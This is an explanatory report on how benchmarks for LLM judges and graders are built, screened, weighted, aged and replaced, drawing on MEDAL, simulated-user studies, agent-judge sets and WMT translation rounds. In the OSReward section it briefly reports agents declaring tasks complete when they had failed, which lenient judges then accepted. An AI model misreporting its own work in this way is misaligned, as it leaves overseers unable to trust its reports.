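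For MEDAL, Mendonça and colleagues used eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters: two sizes of Aya Expanse, two of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen2.5, and Phi-3.5-mini. They acknowledge that these small and medium-sized models don't represent the state of the art. All eight date from 2024 and are now outdated themselves. Developers are also unlikely to learn much about a frontier chatbot from some of these models' faults. The Qwen models, for example, often mixed Chinese or English words into their German. Developers can rerun the procedure with newer chatbots, but that won't update the 600 human-rated dialogues in MEDAL.

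### Conversations with simulated users

MEDAL's simulated users were also LLMs. GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 27B received a short scene, a personality, a mood and a language, and started a conversation that fitted them. In one case, the scene was about someone annoyed at having dropped something, and the personality was that of a Python developer. The user wrote in French that he had spilled coffee on his keyboard. The chatbot suggested removing the coffee with a spatula or bread knife, which a human rater marked as lacking common sense.

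Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked every user message and triggered a new version if it sounded unnatural or more like an assistant than a user. Combining 400 scenes, two simulated users and six languages gave 4,800 opening messages. Each went to all eight chatbots, for a total of 38,400 dialogues. GPT-4.1 then flagged 6.44% of the dialogues as malformed, mostly because the simulated user had taken on the chatbot's role. Removing them left 35,927.

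People rated how human the simulated users sounded in the 600 dialogues chosen for the final set. The simulated users scored 4 or 5 out of 5 in 98% of the dialogues, even counting only the lower score where there were two raters. But simulated users who each sound human can still, as a group, be much more polite or helpful than real users.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, directly compared simulated users with people. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the customer service agent in both cases.

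| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |

The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Simulators gave more details at once and rarely got angry, which made the agent's job easier. A benchmark with simulated users can therefore overstate a chatbot's quality even if its grader makes no mistakes. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour than with people, but the researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions. The human customers were playing assigned roles, so the gap may differ with real customers.

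In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead took 1,000 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulators that relied on a prompt wrote 309 to 2,102. Simulated users also praised the chatbot much more often. UserLM, a simulator trained on real users' messages, behaved most like real users overall, but its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the test conversations.

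The real users had talked to older chatbots, so GPT-4o-mini's better answers may explain part of the difference in praise. The researchers also warn that these logs may not represent how people use chatbots now, so the user's side of a conversation can become outdated too. Replacing the chatbot's responses wouldn't fully update such logs, because each later user message replies to what the old chatbot said.

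An LLM judge's ratings aren't enough to establish how realistic simulated users are. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge scored simulated users higher than the reference dialogues (0.851 versus 0.772 on average), partly because its instructions favoured longer conversations.

MEDAL's simulated users may make chatbots look better, and graders look less accurate, than real users would. Mendonça and colleagues note that a cooperative simulated user rarely points out a chatbot's mistake, whereas a real user's complaint can help a grader notice it.

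Running every test with people would be expensive. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then testing the agents with people on a smaller set of easier and harder tasks from each domain. If the ranking of agents changes, the simulated results aren't reliable.

### The cost of finding rare faults

In MEDAL, GPT-4.1 checked all the remaining dialogues for eight faults. It found false information in 2.7% of the dialogues from the chatbot with the fewest such errors. If that is the true rate, people would have to read about 3,700 of that chatbot's dialogues, chosen at random, to find 100 cases.

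A screening model reduces the reading by choosing which dialogues people see. Its recall is another name for its sensitivity, and its precision is the share of flagged dialogues that are faulty. To find N cases,

dialogues to read = N / precision

dialogues to generate = N / (fault rate × recall)

At 40% precision and 60% recall, people would read 250 dialogues from a pool of about 6,200. MEDAL's raters received five hours' pay for 100 dialogues, which is three minutes per dialogue.

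| Method | Dialogues generated | Dialogues read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 3,700 | 3,700 | 185 hours |
| Screening | 6,200 | 250 | 12.5 hours |

The saving is larger for agents because their work takes longer to check. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that its annotators needed about 20 minutes to review a customer service run and 30 minutes for a coding run. At 20 minutes each, 3,700 runs would take more than 1,200 hours to review, and 250 runs would take about 83 hours.

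The 2.7% figure itself comes from GPT-4.1's screening. If GPT-4.1 had the precision and recall in this example, the true rate would be 0.027 × 0.4 / 0.6, or 1.8%, and a random search would take about 5,600 dialogues. Mendonça and colleagues think GPT-4.1 probably overestimates how common faults are, though it also misses some.

They used GPT-4.1's labels to choose 100 dialogues per language. They first excluded dialogues in which the chatbot had switched languages, because simple rules can detect those. Next they took one dialogue with no detected faults from each pairing of a simulated user and a chatbot. They then added dialogues with different faults, balancing the overall scores and the number of dialogues from each chatbot.

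### Faults that the screening model misses

An evaluation set screened by a model contains mostly the faults that the model can detect. In this invented example, half the faults are obvious and half are subtle.

| Type of fault | Share of all faults | Caught by the screening model | Share of faults in the screened set | Caught by a new grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50% | 90% | 75% | 80% |
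| Subtle | 50% | 30% | 25% | 40% |

The new grader catches 60% of all faults but 70% of those in the screened set, so screening can give a new set the same bias towards obvious faults that the old sets have.

The bias is greatest when researchers test the screening model itself. If that model repeated its original verdicts, it would catch every fault in the set, although it had missed 40% of the faults in the pool. MEDAL used GPT-4.1 to choose the dialogues and also, with a longer prompt, as one of the judges it tested. GPT-4.1 had the highest overall recall. Mendonça and colleagues cite this to support using it as the screen, but the selection could have produced that result. They acknowledge that their set contains too many of the faults GPT-4.1 can detect.

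Screening can also make a grader look worse. Of the 250 dialogues the screening model flagged, 150 were sound. Other models may wrongly flag these too, which would make a grader's specificity lower on them than on ordinary sound dialogues.

Counsel shows how screening limits what a test can measure. Pisupati and colleagues had LLM judges mark errors in the work of agents built on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B. To save time, human reviewers checked only the steps the judges had marked. The reviewers agreed with the location of about 88% of the errors marked by the best judge. This figure measures precision, so a judge that marked one obvious error and missed all the others would score 100%. The researchers acknowledge that their design favours precision over recall.

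### Rating some of the unflagged dialogues

Researchers can correct for screening by having people also rate a random sample of the unflagged dialogues. Each rated dialogue gets a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability that it was chosen. In this example, people rate all the flagged dialogues and one in ten of the rest.

| Group | In the pool | Rated | Weight | Faults found | Faults the grader caught |
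|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 250 | 1 | 100 | 70 |
| Not flagged | 5,950 | 595 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The seven faults in the second row represent about 70 in the pool, so the estimated total is 170, of which the grader caught about 100. Its estimated sensitivity is therefore 59%, close to the true 60%. Without weights, the estimate would be 73 out of 107, or 68%. The weights also correct the estimated fault rate from 12.7%, the unweighted rate among the rated dialogues, to 2.7%.

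This approach requires people to rate 845 dialogues instead of 250, and its estimate is less certain because it depends heavily on seven cases. With so few cases, the true number of faults among the unflagged dialogues could be anywhere from about 30 to 140. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by rating more of the unflagged dialogues that a second model marks as doubtful, as long as they record the higher probability of selecting those dialogues and lower their weight to match.

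*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same weighting for estimating how much online content breaks a platform's rules. It warns against basing a Rogan-Gladen correction on error rates from a sample chosen for convenience. When violations are rare, measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough requires checking many examples that don't break the rules.

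The weights require known selection probabilities. MEDAL's step-by-step balancing doesn't provide them directly, but researchers could estimate them by repeating the selection many times on the stored pool. Other methods choose the sample to suit a particular measurement. *Metric Match* (2026), for example, uses scores from several models to pick texts for people to rate, so that a small sample gives an accurate estimate of how closely a judge's scores follow human ones.

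### Human ratings and their mistakes

Ten annotators with training in linguistics or computational linguistics rated the 600 MEDAL dialogues. Each language had two annotators, except German and Spanish, which had one each. For each dialogue, they marked whether the chatbot was ever uninterpretable, unsafe, repetitive, incoherent, irrelevant or factually wrong, and whether it lacked empathy or common sense. They also rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. In total, they made 9,000 judgments across these nine dimensions.

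Pairs of annotators agreed on more than 89% of judgments on average, partly because some faults were rare. In French, they agreed on 97% of judgments about empathy, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.39. Alpha was higher for factual errors, between 0.74 and 0.84 in the four languages with two annotators.

People also miss faults. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators looked for clues about speakers, such as whether they were vegetarian. For eight of nine labels, more than 90% of the clues they marked were correct, but they often found only about half of the clues present. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that when annotators make such mistakes, a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with them rather than its accuracy.

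Suppose there are 100 faults, of which a grader catches 60 and people notice 50. If their misses are unrelated, the grader catches about 30 of the 50 that people noticed, so its measured sensitivity is still 60%, but its other 30 correct flags count as false alarms. If people and the grader miss the same subtle faults, its measured sensitivity could be as high as 100%.

Showing annotators a model's verdict could help them notice more but might also sway them. *WhoSaidIt* therefore revealed the model's answers only after annotators had made their own first judgments. In Counsel, annotators saw each judge's criticism before deciding whether it was right.

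Careful rating is affordable for a set of moderate size. PRIMEAPE's annotators took an average of 12 minutes to compare two responses on five criteria and explain their choices, at about $25 an hour. For 2,205 comparisons, that comes to about 440 hours and $11,000, before training and review. The safety comparisons yielded little information, because 94.6% of them were ties. The share of ties for naturalness ranged from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French, which may reflect different habits among the annotators as well as different responses.

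### Why model-written ratings are a poor substitute

LLMs could rate thousands of dialogues for much less money, but a grader tested against their ratings would be marked correct when it made the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that the best judges of computer-using agents tended to fail on the same runs. A majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs, but a vote couldn't show which one.

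Sun and colleagues trained a grader on model-written labels, keeping only runs on which strong judges largely agreed. This method is less suitable for a test set because discarding disagreements removes many of the hardest cases. For their test set, three people labelled every run and two senior reviewers settled disagreements, which took about 800 hours in total.

Model-written ratings can also favour the chatbots. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the customer service agent higher than the people who had talked to it did, by 18% of the scale for overall quality and 55% for how human the agent seemed. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so the direction of the bias depended on the question.

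### How graders performed on MEDAL

Mendonça and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges, including GPT-4.1, o3, and GPT-5 with and without reasoning. They measured fault detection with F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A grader with 40% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.48. For each fault, the researchers calculated one F1 score for detecting it and another for recognizing dialogues without it.

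All the judges did about as well as people at recognizing dialogues without a given fault, but detecting faults was harder. For missing empathy and missing common sense, F1 was below 0.4 even for the best judges. Human annotators, tested against each other, did significantly better than the best judge on every fault except uninterpretable responses. Reasoning models usually did better than versions without reasoning, mainly because they missed fewer faults, but there was little difference for OpenAI's models.

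A program can easily match people's judgments on dialogues without faults. If 10% of dialogues have a certain fault, a program that marks every dialogue as free of that fault has an F1 of 0.95 for recognizing the dialogues without it. The low scores for faults in empathy and common sense are more informative, although few dialogues had these faults and people disagreed about some of them.

F1 also depends on the share of dialogues in the set that are faulty. The screening model in the earlier example has a recall of 60% and wrongly flags 2.5% of sound dialogues. Its F1 is 0.48 if 2.7% of dialogues are faulty, but would be 0.71 if 20% were. A set enriched with faults can therefore overstate how well a grader will do in normal use, even if the faults are no easier to detect. Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because they don't depend on how common faults are.

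For overall quality, o3 had the highest Spearman correlation with human ratings, 0.48, and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest, 0.28. Both are well below LLM-Eval's 0.71 on FED conversations, even though MEDAL's balanced selection should have widened the spread of quality and raised the correlations. But MEDAL had only one or two raters per dialogue, compared with FED's five, and combining six languages, each with its own raters, adds more noise. The gap is consistent with newer chatbots being harder to grade, but doesn't prove that they are.

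### Test sets from frontier models

Several test sets from 2026 use stronger models than MEDAL did, mostly as agents. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs by agents built on Claude 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5, without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. In *iOSWorld* (2026), people labelled 128 runs by a phone agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 and 64 by agents built on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. Judges that were larger or from the agent's own model family didn't agree with the human labels any better. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) collected human labels for individual steps, because an agent can reach the right result in a bad way.

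Small samples limit the precision of some of these tests. With 100 runs, an agreement rate can have a margin of error of up to 10 points, and with the 20 runs per agent in *MM-ToolSandBox*, the margin can exceed 20 points.

OSReward shows most clearly whether judges overrate current systems. It includes 1,019 runs, 43% of which people judged successful. The last column is calculated from each judge's accuracy on successful and failed runs.

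| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs caught | Success rate the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 81.8% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 74% |

Most of the 27 judges were too lenient, often accepting a failed run because the agent had reported the task complete. But the best judge's estimate was only about three points too high, and Claude Haiku's was slightly too low. The choice of judge therefore strongly affects how much a benchmark overstates an agent's success.

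Sun and colleagues also selected 284 difficult runs, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8's balanced accuracy fell from 90.0% on the full set to 69.7% on these. Selecting by human disagreement avoids favouring faults that one screening model can detect, but people must first label every run. Disputed runs are also more likely to have wrong labels, even after review, so labelling errors may explain some of the 20-point drop.

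## When to replace an evaluation set and how to keep scores comparable

An evaluation set begins to age as soon as researchers finish it. All the chatbots in MEDAL date from 2024, for example, so a developer who tests a grader on it today is again relying on outdated responses. Replacing a set too late gives misleading results, but frequent replacement costs money and makes it harder to compare scores from different years.

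### Four signs that a set needs replacing

The most obvious sign that an evaluation set needs replacing is that most systems score close to the maximum. While developing the translation model described in *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Cohere dropped a test of text with Markdown formatting because its base models already scored almost perfectly on it.

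An evaluation set may also need replacing when the differences between systems are smaller than the margin of error. Adding prompts reduces the margin, and harder prompts can widen the differences. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce English texts that Google Translate handled badly. Gemini either altered texts from WMT's 2024 translation competition or wrote new ones, and revised each text several times after seeing the translation. The table shows how two automatic graders scored four other systems on these texts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

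| System | Original WMT24 texts | Altered texts | Invented texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 86.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.9 | 83.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3 | 81.7 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.2 | 82.2 | 70.2 |

On the original texts, the bottom three systems scored within a point of one another, and o4-mini led the next best system by 2.1 points. Its lead grew to 2.9 points on the altered texts and 7.3 on the invented ones. But the harder texts were also less realistic, with average naturalness scores of 93 for the original texts, 83 for the altered ones and 30 for the invented ones. Very hard prompts can therefore separate systems well without showing how they handle ordinary requests.

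The most direct way to check a set that tests graders is to have people rate a small sample of current responses and see how often the grader agrees with them. Suppose a grader agrees with people on 85% of the stored responses. With 100 new ratings, the margin of error is about seven points, so the check would usually detect a fall to 75% but miss a fall to 80%. With 400 ratings, the margin is about 3.5 points.

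Developers can also check whether anyone still uses the systems that generated the responses. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) tested LLM judges on results from search systems of 2019, 2020 and 2023. They used the 2023 set as the main test because it was the most recent one publicly available. A set's age is a reason to collect a fresh sample, but age alone doesn't prove that the set has stopped working, as Voorhees and colleagues showed with search judgments from 1999.

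### Easy questions and old responses

These signs point to two different problems. If the prompts are too easy, current chatbots make few mistakes on them. Old responses contain mistakes that current chatbots may no longer make, however hard the prompts are.

| Problem | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | Scores no longer separate strong chatbots | Write or select harder prompts |
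| Old responses | Graders face outdated mistakes | Run current chatbots on the prompts and have people rate the results |

Running current chatbots usually costs much less than collecting human judgments. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) lists costs that add up to about $411 for translating the main test set with 14 LLMs, including $251 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. PRIMEAPE's 2,205 human comparisons cost about $11,000.

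New responses to easy prompts don't help much with testing graders, because people have to read many of them to find a mistake. Hard prompts don't help either if the stored responses come from chatbots that nobody uses. A developer who notices that agreement has fallen should therefore find out whether the prompts or the responses are causing the drop before replacing the whole set.

### WMT's yearly renewal

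WMT replaces both the texts and the systems every year. For the 2025 round, the organizers collected English news articles from February 2025, social media posts from March and April, and a story published in April. Texts this recent are less likely to be in a system's training data.

The organizers also looked for harder texts. They used a small model to estimate how hard each document would be to translate, based only on the original text. They then kept the hardest news, speech and social media documents and removed garbled ones by hand. The literary texts, which didn't go through this selection, were the easiest. Speech was the hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors.

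*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic graders on translations by about 20 systems in each language pair. People rated the translations, and the task then used the same texts, translations and ratings to test the graders. Because the graders are tested on translations from the same round, nobody has to assume that their agreement with human ratings on old translations carries over to new ones.

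Strong LLM judges were the best at ranking whole systems. But on single passages, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore made up the top three groups of graders. These older methods, which compare a translation with a human one, beat the LLM judges and the newer graders trained on human ratings that had led in recent years. This result surprised Lavie and colleagues, who have only partly analysed it. A developer relying on the previous year's results could have chosen the wrong grader for single passages.

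In one case, automatic graders also overrated a current system on fresh data. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the combined automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably lower than the best systems. In the human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs. The texts and translations were all new, so renewing the set didn't prevent the mistake, but comparing the ranking with human ratings revealed it. Old data may still have contributed, since three of the five graders in the automatic ranking dated from 2023 or 2024 and were trained on earlier human ratings. Developers may also have trained their systems to score well with these graders.

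For 2026, the organizers also changed the rating method. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes the new method, in which a rater judges several translations of a text at once. WMT planned to have people rate every system except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to choose which ones people would see. To limit the cost, it planned to sample weaker systems less and less often as the evaluation went on.

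According to WMT (2026), graders were again to be tested on the same translations and human ratings. The translation systems were current. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a grader that ranked GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models such as Qwen 3.5 9B near the bottom. The WMT26 findings paper on graders, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), concludes in its title that compact open models are competitive. This matters because a cheap grader is easier to retest every year.

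Changing the rating method and the texts together makes it harder to compare 2026 with earlier years. If a grader's agreement with people changes between 2025 and 2026, the cause could be the texts, the systems or the ratings. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes another grader in the competition, notes that developers had only older kinds of ratings and couldn't know how the new method would affect results.

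### One system on the texts of 2024 and 2026

Two years earlier, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) had declared machine translation "not solved yet" in the title of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Cohere's researchers later tested how difficult the WMT24 texts still were by having people rate one unchanged system on those texts and on the WMT26 texts. The table shows the share of passages in which the raters found at least one major error.

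| Language | WMT24 texts | WMT26 texts | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% | +20.7 |
| Arabic | 19.7% | 34.9% | +15.2 |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% | +14.3 |
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% | +14.2 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6% | 17.5% | +10.9 |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% | +6.3 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 14.4% | 18.1% | +3.7 |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% | −0.4 |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% | −10.6 |
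| Average | 15.8% | 24.0% | +8.2 |

Kocmi and colleagues conclude that the WMT24 texts are much easier and nearly solved for languages with plenty of training data. This fits French and Portuguese better than German or Korean, where more than a fifth of passages still had a major error. Contrary to the trend, Korean had far fewer errors on the newer texts, while the error rate for Italian hardly changed.

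The two evaluations were in different months, with slightly different raters and different competing systems. The labels on the rating slider also changed, though the researchers argue that the change had little effect on how people marked major errors. The researchers disclose that Kocmi, the lead author, also helps organize WMT's translation competition.

Passage length could also matter, because a longer passage has more room for an error. If errors occur at a constant rate per word, making passages about 60% longer would alone raise 15.8% to 24.0%. Also reporting errors per 100 words would make the comparison more convincing.

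Because the system stayed the same, the results are about easy questions, not old responses. They show that a strong translator may make fewer mistakes on older texts, which can make it look better than it would on newer ones. They don't show whether a grader is less accurate on newer translations.

The paper's automatic scores illustrate how an older test can hide differences between current systems. The researchers used xCOMET-XL, an older trained grader, to score systems on WMT24++, which extends the WMT24 texts to 55 languages and dialects. They used GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader on the WMT26 texts.

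| System | WMT24++ with xCOMET-XL | WMT26 with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL NextGen | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| Command A+ | 81.0 | 76.5 |
| Google Translate | 80.8 | 68.2 |
| North Small Translate | 80.6 | 83.6 |

The four systems are 1.2 points apart on the older test and 15.4 points apart on the newer one. Both the texts and the grader changed, so we can't attribute the wider gap to harder texts alone. Cohere also used an LLM judge's scores to train North Small Translate, which may have raised its scores from GPT-5.6 Sol.

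### Yearly, triggered and continuous replacement

Developers can replace an evaluation set on a fixed date, replace it when a check shows a problem, or add new ratings continuously. In this hypothetical comparison, a full set needs 1,000 human ratings and each quarterly check needs 100.

| Schedule | Ratings over three years | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 3,000 | Changes between rounds |
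| After a failed quarterly check | 1,200 for checks, plus 1,000 per replacement | Changes too small for 100 ratings to detect |
| Continuous, about 83 a month | 3,000 | Sudden changes, because each month's sample is small |

Waiting for a failed check before replacing the set saves ratings only if replacements are rare. Over three years, it takes 2,200 ratings with one replacement but 3,200 with two, which is more than yearly replacement takes. Developers can reduce the number of new ratings they need by including the ratings from the checks in the next set. They also have to allow for false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of failing when nothing has changed, four independent checks a year give a 19% chance of at least one needless replacement.

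Yearly rounds are easier to plan, and many developers can share the cost, as they do at WMT. They suit fields where several important models appear each year. Their main weakness is that a model released just after a round may go without human ratings for most of a year.

Continuous collection keeps the set current, but the raters and prompts may change gradually along with the chatbots. In the example, a month's ratings have a margin of error of almost eight points if agreement is around 85%. Developers would have to combine several months of ratings to detect a small change, and by then the chatbots may have changed again.

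Dietz and colleagues suggest collecting working versions of recent search systems every year, judging the new documents these systems find, and testing LLM judges again. They point out that researchers often cite a judge's success on old systems as evidence that it will work on future ones, although nobody has tested this. Judges built on outdated LLMs may fail to detect a real advance.

They also describe a shared competition called a "Coopetition". Some teams would enter search or answer-writing systems, some would enter LLM judges, and others would alter documents to try to fool both. The competition would use new topics and new human judgments each year. Researchers would use the best judge until the next round, then replace it if a better one appeared.

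WMT already does much of this for translation, which suggests the plan is workable. But Dietz and colleagues haven't tested it, and replacing the judge each year would itself make scores harder to compare across years. Researchers would have to rescore earlier results with the new judge to tell whether the systems had improved or the new judge was more lenient.

### Linking old and new scores with anchors

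To compare scores from different rounds, researchers can include anchors, which are responses or systems that appear in both. Suppose people rated a set of anchor responses at 4.2 out of 5 on average in the old round, with a standard deviation of 0.6. In the new round, people rate the same responses again, and the average is 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The responses haven't changed, so the scale must have. A simple formula converts an old score to the new scale:

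new score = new average + (new spread / old spread) × (old score − old average)

For a chatbot that scored 4.5 in the old round, this gives 3.8 + (0.8 / 0.6) × (4.5 − 4.2), or 4.2 on the new round's scale. Another chatbot that scores 4.3 in the new round is therefore slightly better, even though its raw score is lower. Subtracting only the 0.4-point drop in the average would give 4.1, because that ignores the wider spread of the new ratings.

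The formula is reliable only for scores close to those of the anchors. It would turn an old score of 2.0 into 0.87, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. Anchors should therefore include both good and poor responses. The number of raters per response should also stay the same. With fewer raters, the scores would be noisier and more spread out, and the formula would exaggerate the differences between old chatbots.

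Linking also needs enough anchors. If the anchors' old and new ratings have a correlation of 0.6, the margin of error for the change in the average is about 0.18 points with 50 anchors and 0.09 with 200. With 50 anchors, the difference between 4.3 and the converted 4.2 would be within the margin of error.

An unchanged system can also be an anchor, as in Cohere's comparison, but because the questions differ in each round, its score can change with their difficulty as well as with the raters' standards. To separate the two effects, Cohere could have asked the WMT26 raters to judge some of the WMT24 translations. If they had found major errors in 20% of those passages instead of the original 15.8%, about half of the 8.2-point rise would have come from stricter rating.

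### Changes in raters' standards

Raters may become stricter as they get used to better chatbots, so a response that impressed people in 2020 may seem ordinary now. If standards rise as fast as quality, average ratings stay level and current chatbots look as if they haven't improved. In the example above, a chatbot would have to improve by about 0.4 points on the new scale to keep an average rating of 4.2. If raters became more lenient instead, their ratings would overstate progress.

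Old responses may also get lower ratings because raters see better ones beside them. This is a particular risk with contrastive rating, where people compare several outputs directly. Researchers can reduce it by mixing anchors with new responses in the same proportion each time, without telling raters which responses are old. They should also leave out anchors that are no longer correct, such as a response that names a former prime minister as the current one.

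In the 2025 WMT evaluation, all the raters judged a fixed set of translations, which is close to using anchors. Lavie and colleagues describe this set as a way to check the raters' reliability. It allows raters to be compared within one year. If the organizers reused some of the translations the next year, they could also check whether rating standards had changed.

Clear labels may help keep ratings stable too. For most language pairs, WMT25 raters used a scale on which 0% meant "broken", 33% "flawed", 66% "good" and 100% "perfect". Anchors are still necessary, because people's idea of a good translation can change.

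LLM judges can also drift. Dietz and colleagues warn that providers may update a model without notice or retire it, which can make earlier results impossible to reproduce. Regularly rerunning the judge on the same anchor responses would reveal a change. If its scores for those responses rise while people's ratings stay the same, the judge has become more lenient.

### Keeping trends and reproducibility

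The main objection to replacing evaluation sets is that doing so breaks long-term trends and makes old results hard to check. If a grader's agreement with people was 0.60 on last year's set and is 0.50 on this year's, the grader may have become worse, or the new set may be harder. Researchers who published results on the old set may also find that nobody else uses it.

Numbered versions solve part of this problem. If researchers keep every version available and name the one they used, others can repeat the test. The WMT organizers publish the texts, translations and human ratings from each round, and a shared program calculates how well graders agree with the human ratings. A developer can therefore run a new grader on both earlier rounds and the latest one. Even with the data, a result may not be reproducible if the LLM that served as the judge is no longer available.

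To preserve a trend, researchers need overlapping rounds of evaluation. They can run several of the same chatbots on the old and new prompts, have the same people rate both sets of responses, and use the results to link the scores. If the rating method changes, people should rate some responses by both methods. Overlap takes more work than starting a new series. Even with careful linking, errors accumulate, so a comparison across many years is less precise than one between neighbouring years. If each link has an independent margin of error of 0.18 points, a comparison across four links has a margin of about 0.36.

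Old sets can also serve as regression tests, which check that a new version hasn't lost an ability the previous one had, such as recognizing garbled text. A high score on an old set shows only that the ability is still there, so developers shouldn't average it with results on current responses.

When an evaluation set mixes older and newer chatbots, reporting results by release year shows differences that an overall score can mask. Suppose a grader agrees with people on 90% of 600 responses from chatbots released in 2023, 84% of 300 from 2024 and 70% of 100 from 2026. The overall figure is 86%, but a developer who wants to grade a current chatbot should use the 70%. That figure has a margin of error of about nine points because it is based on only 100 responses, so people should next rate more responses from the 2026 chatbots.
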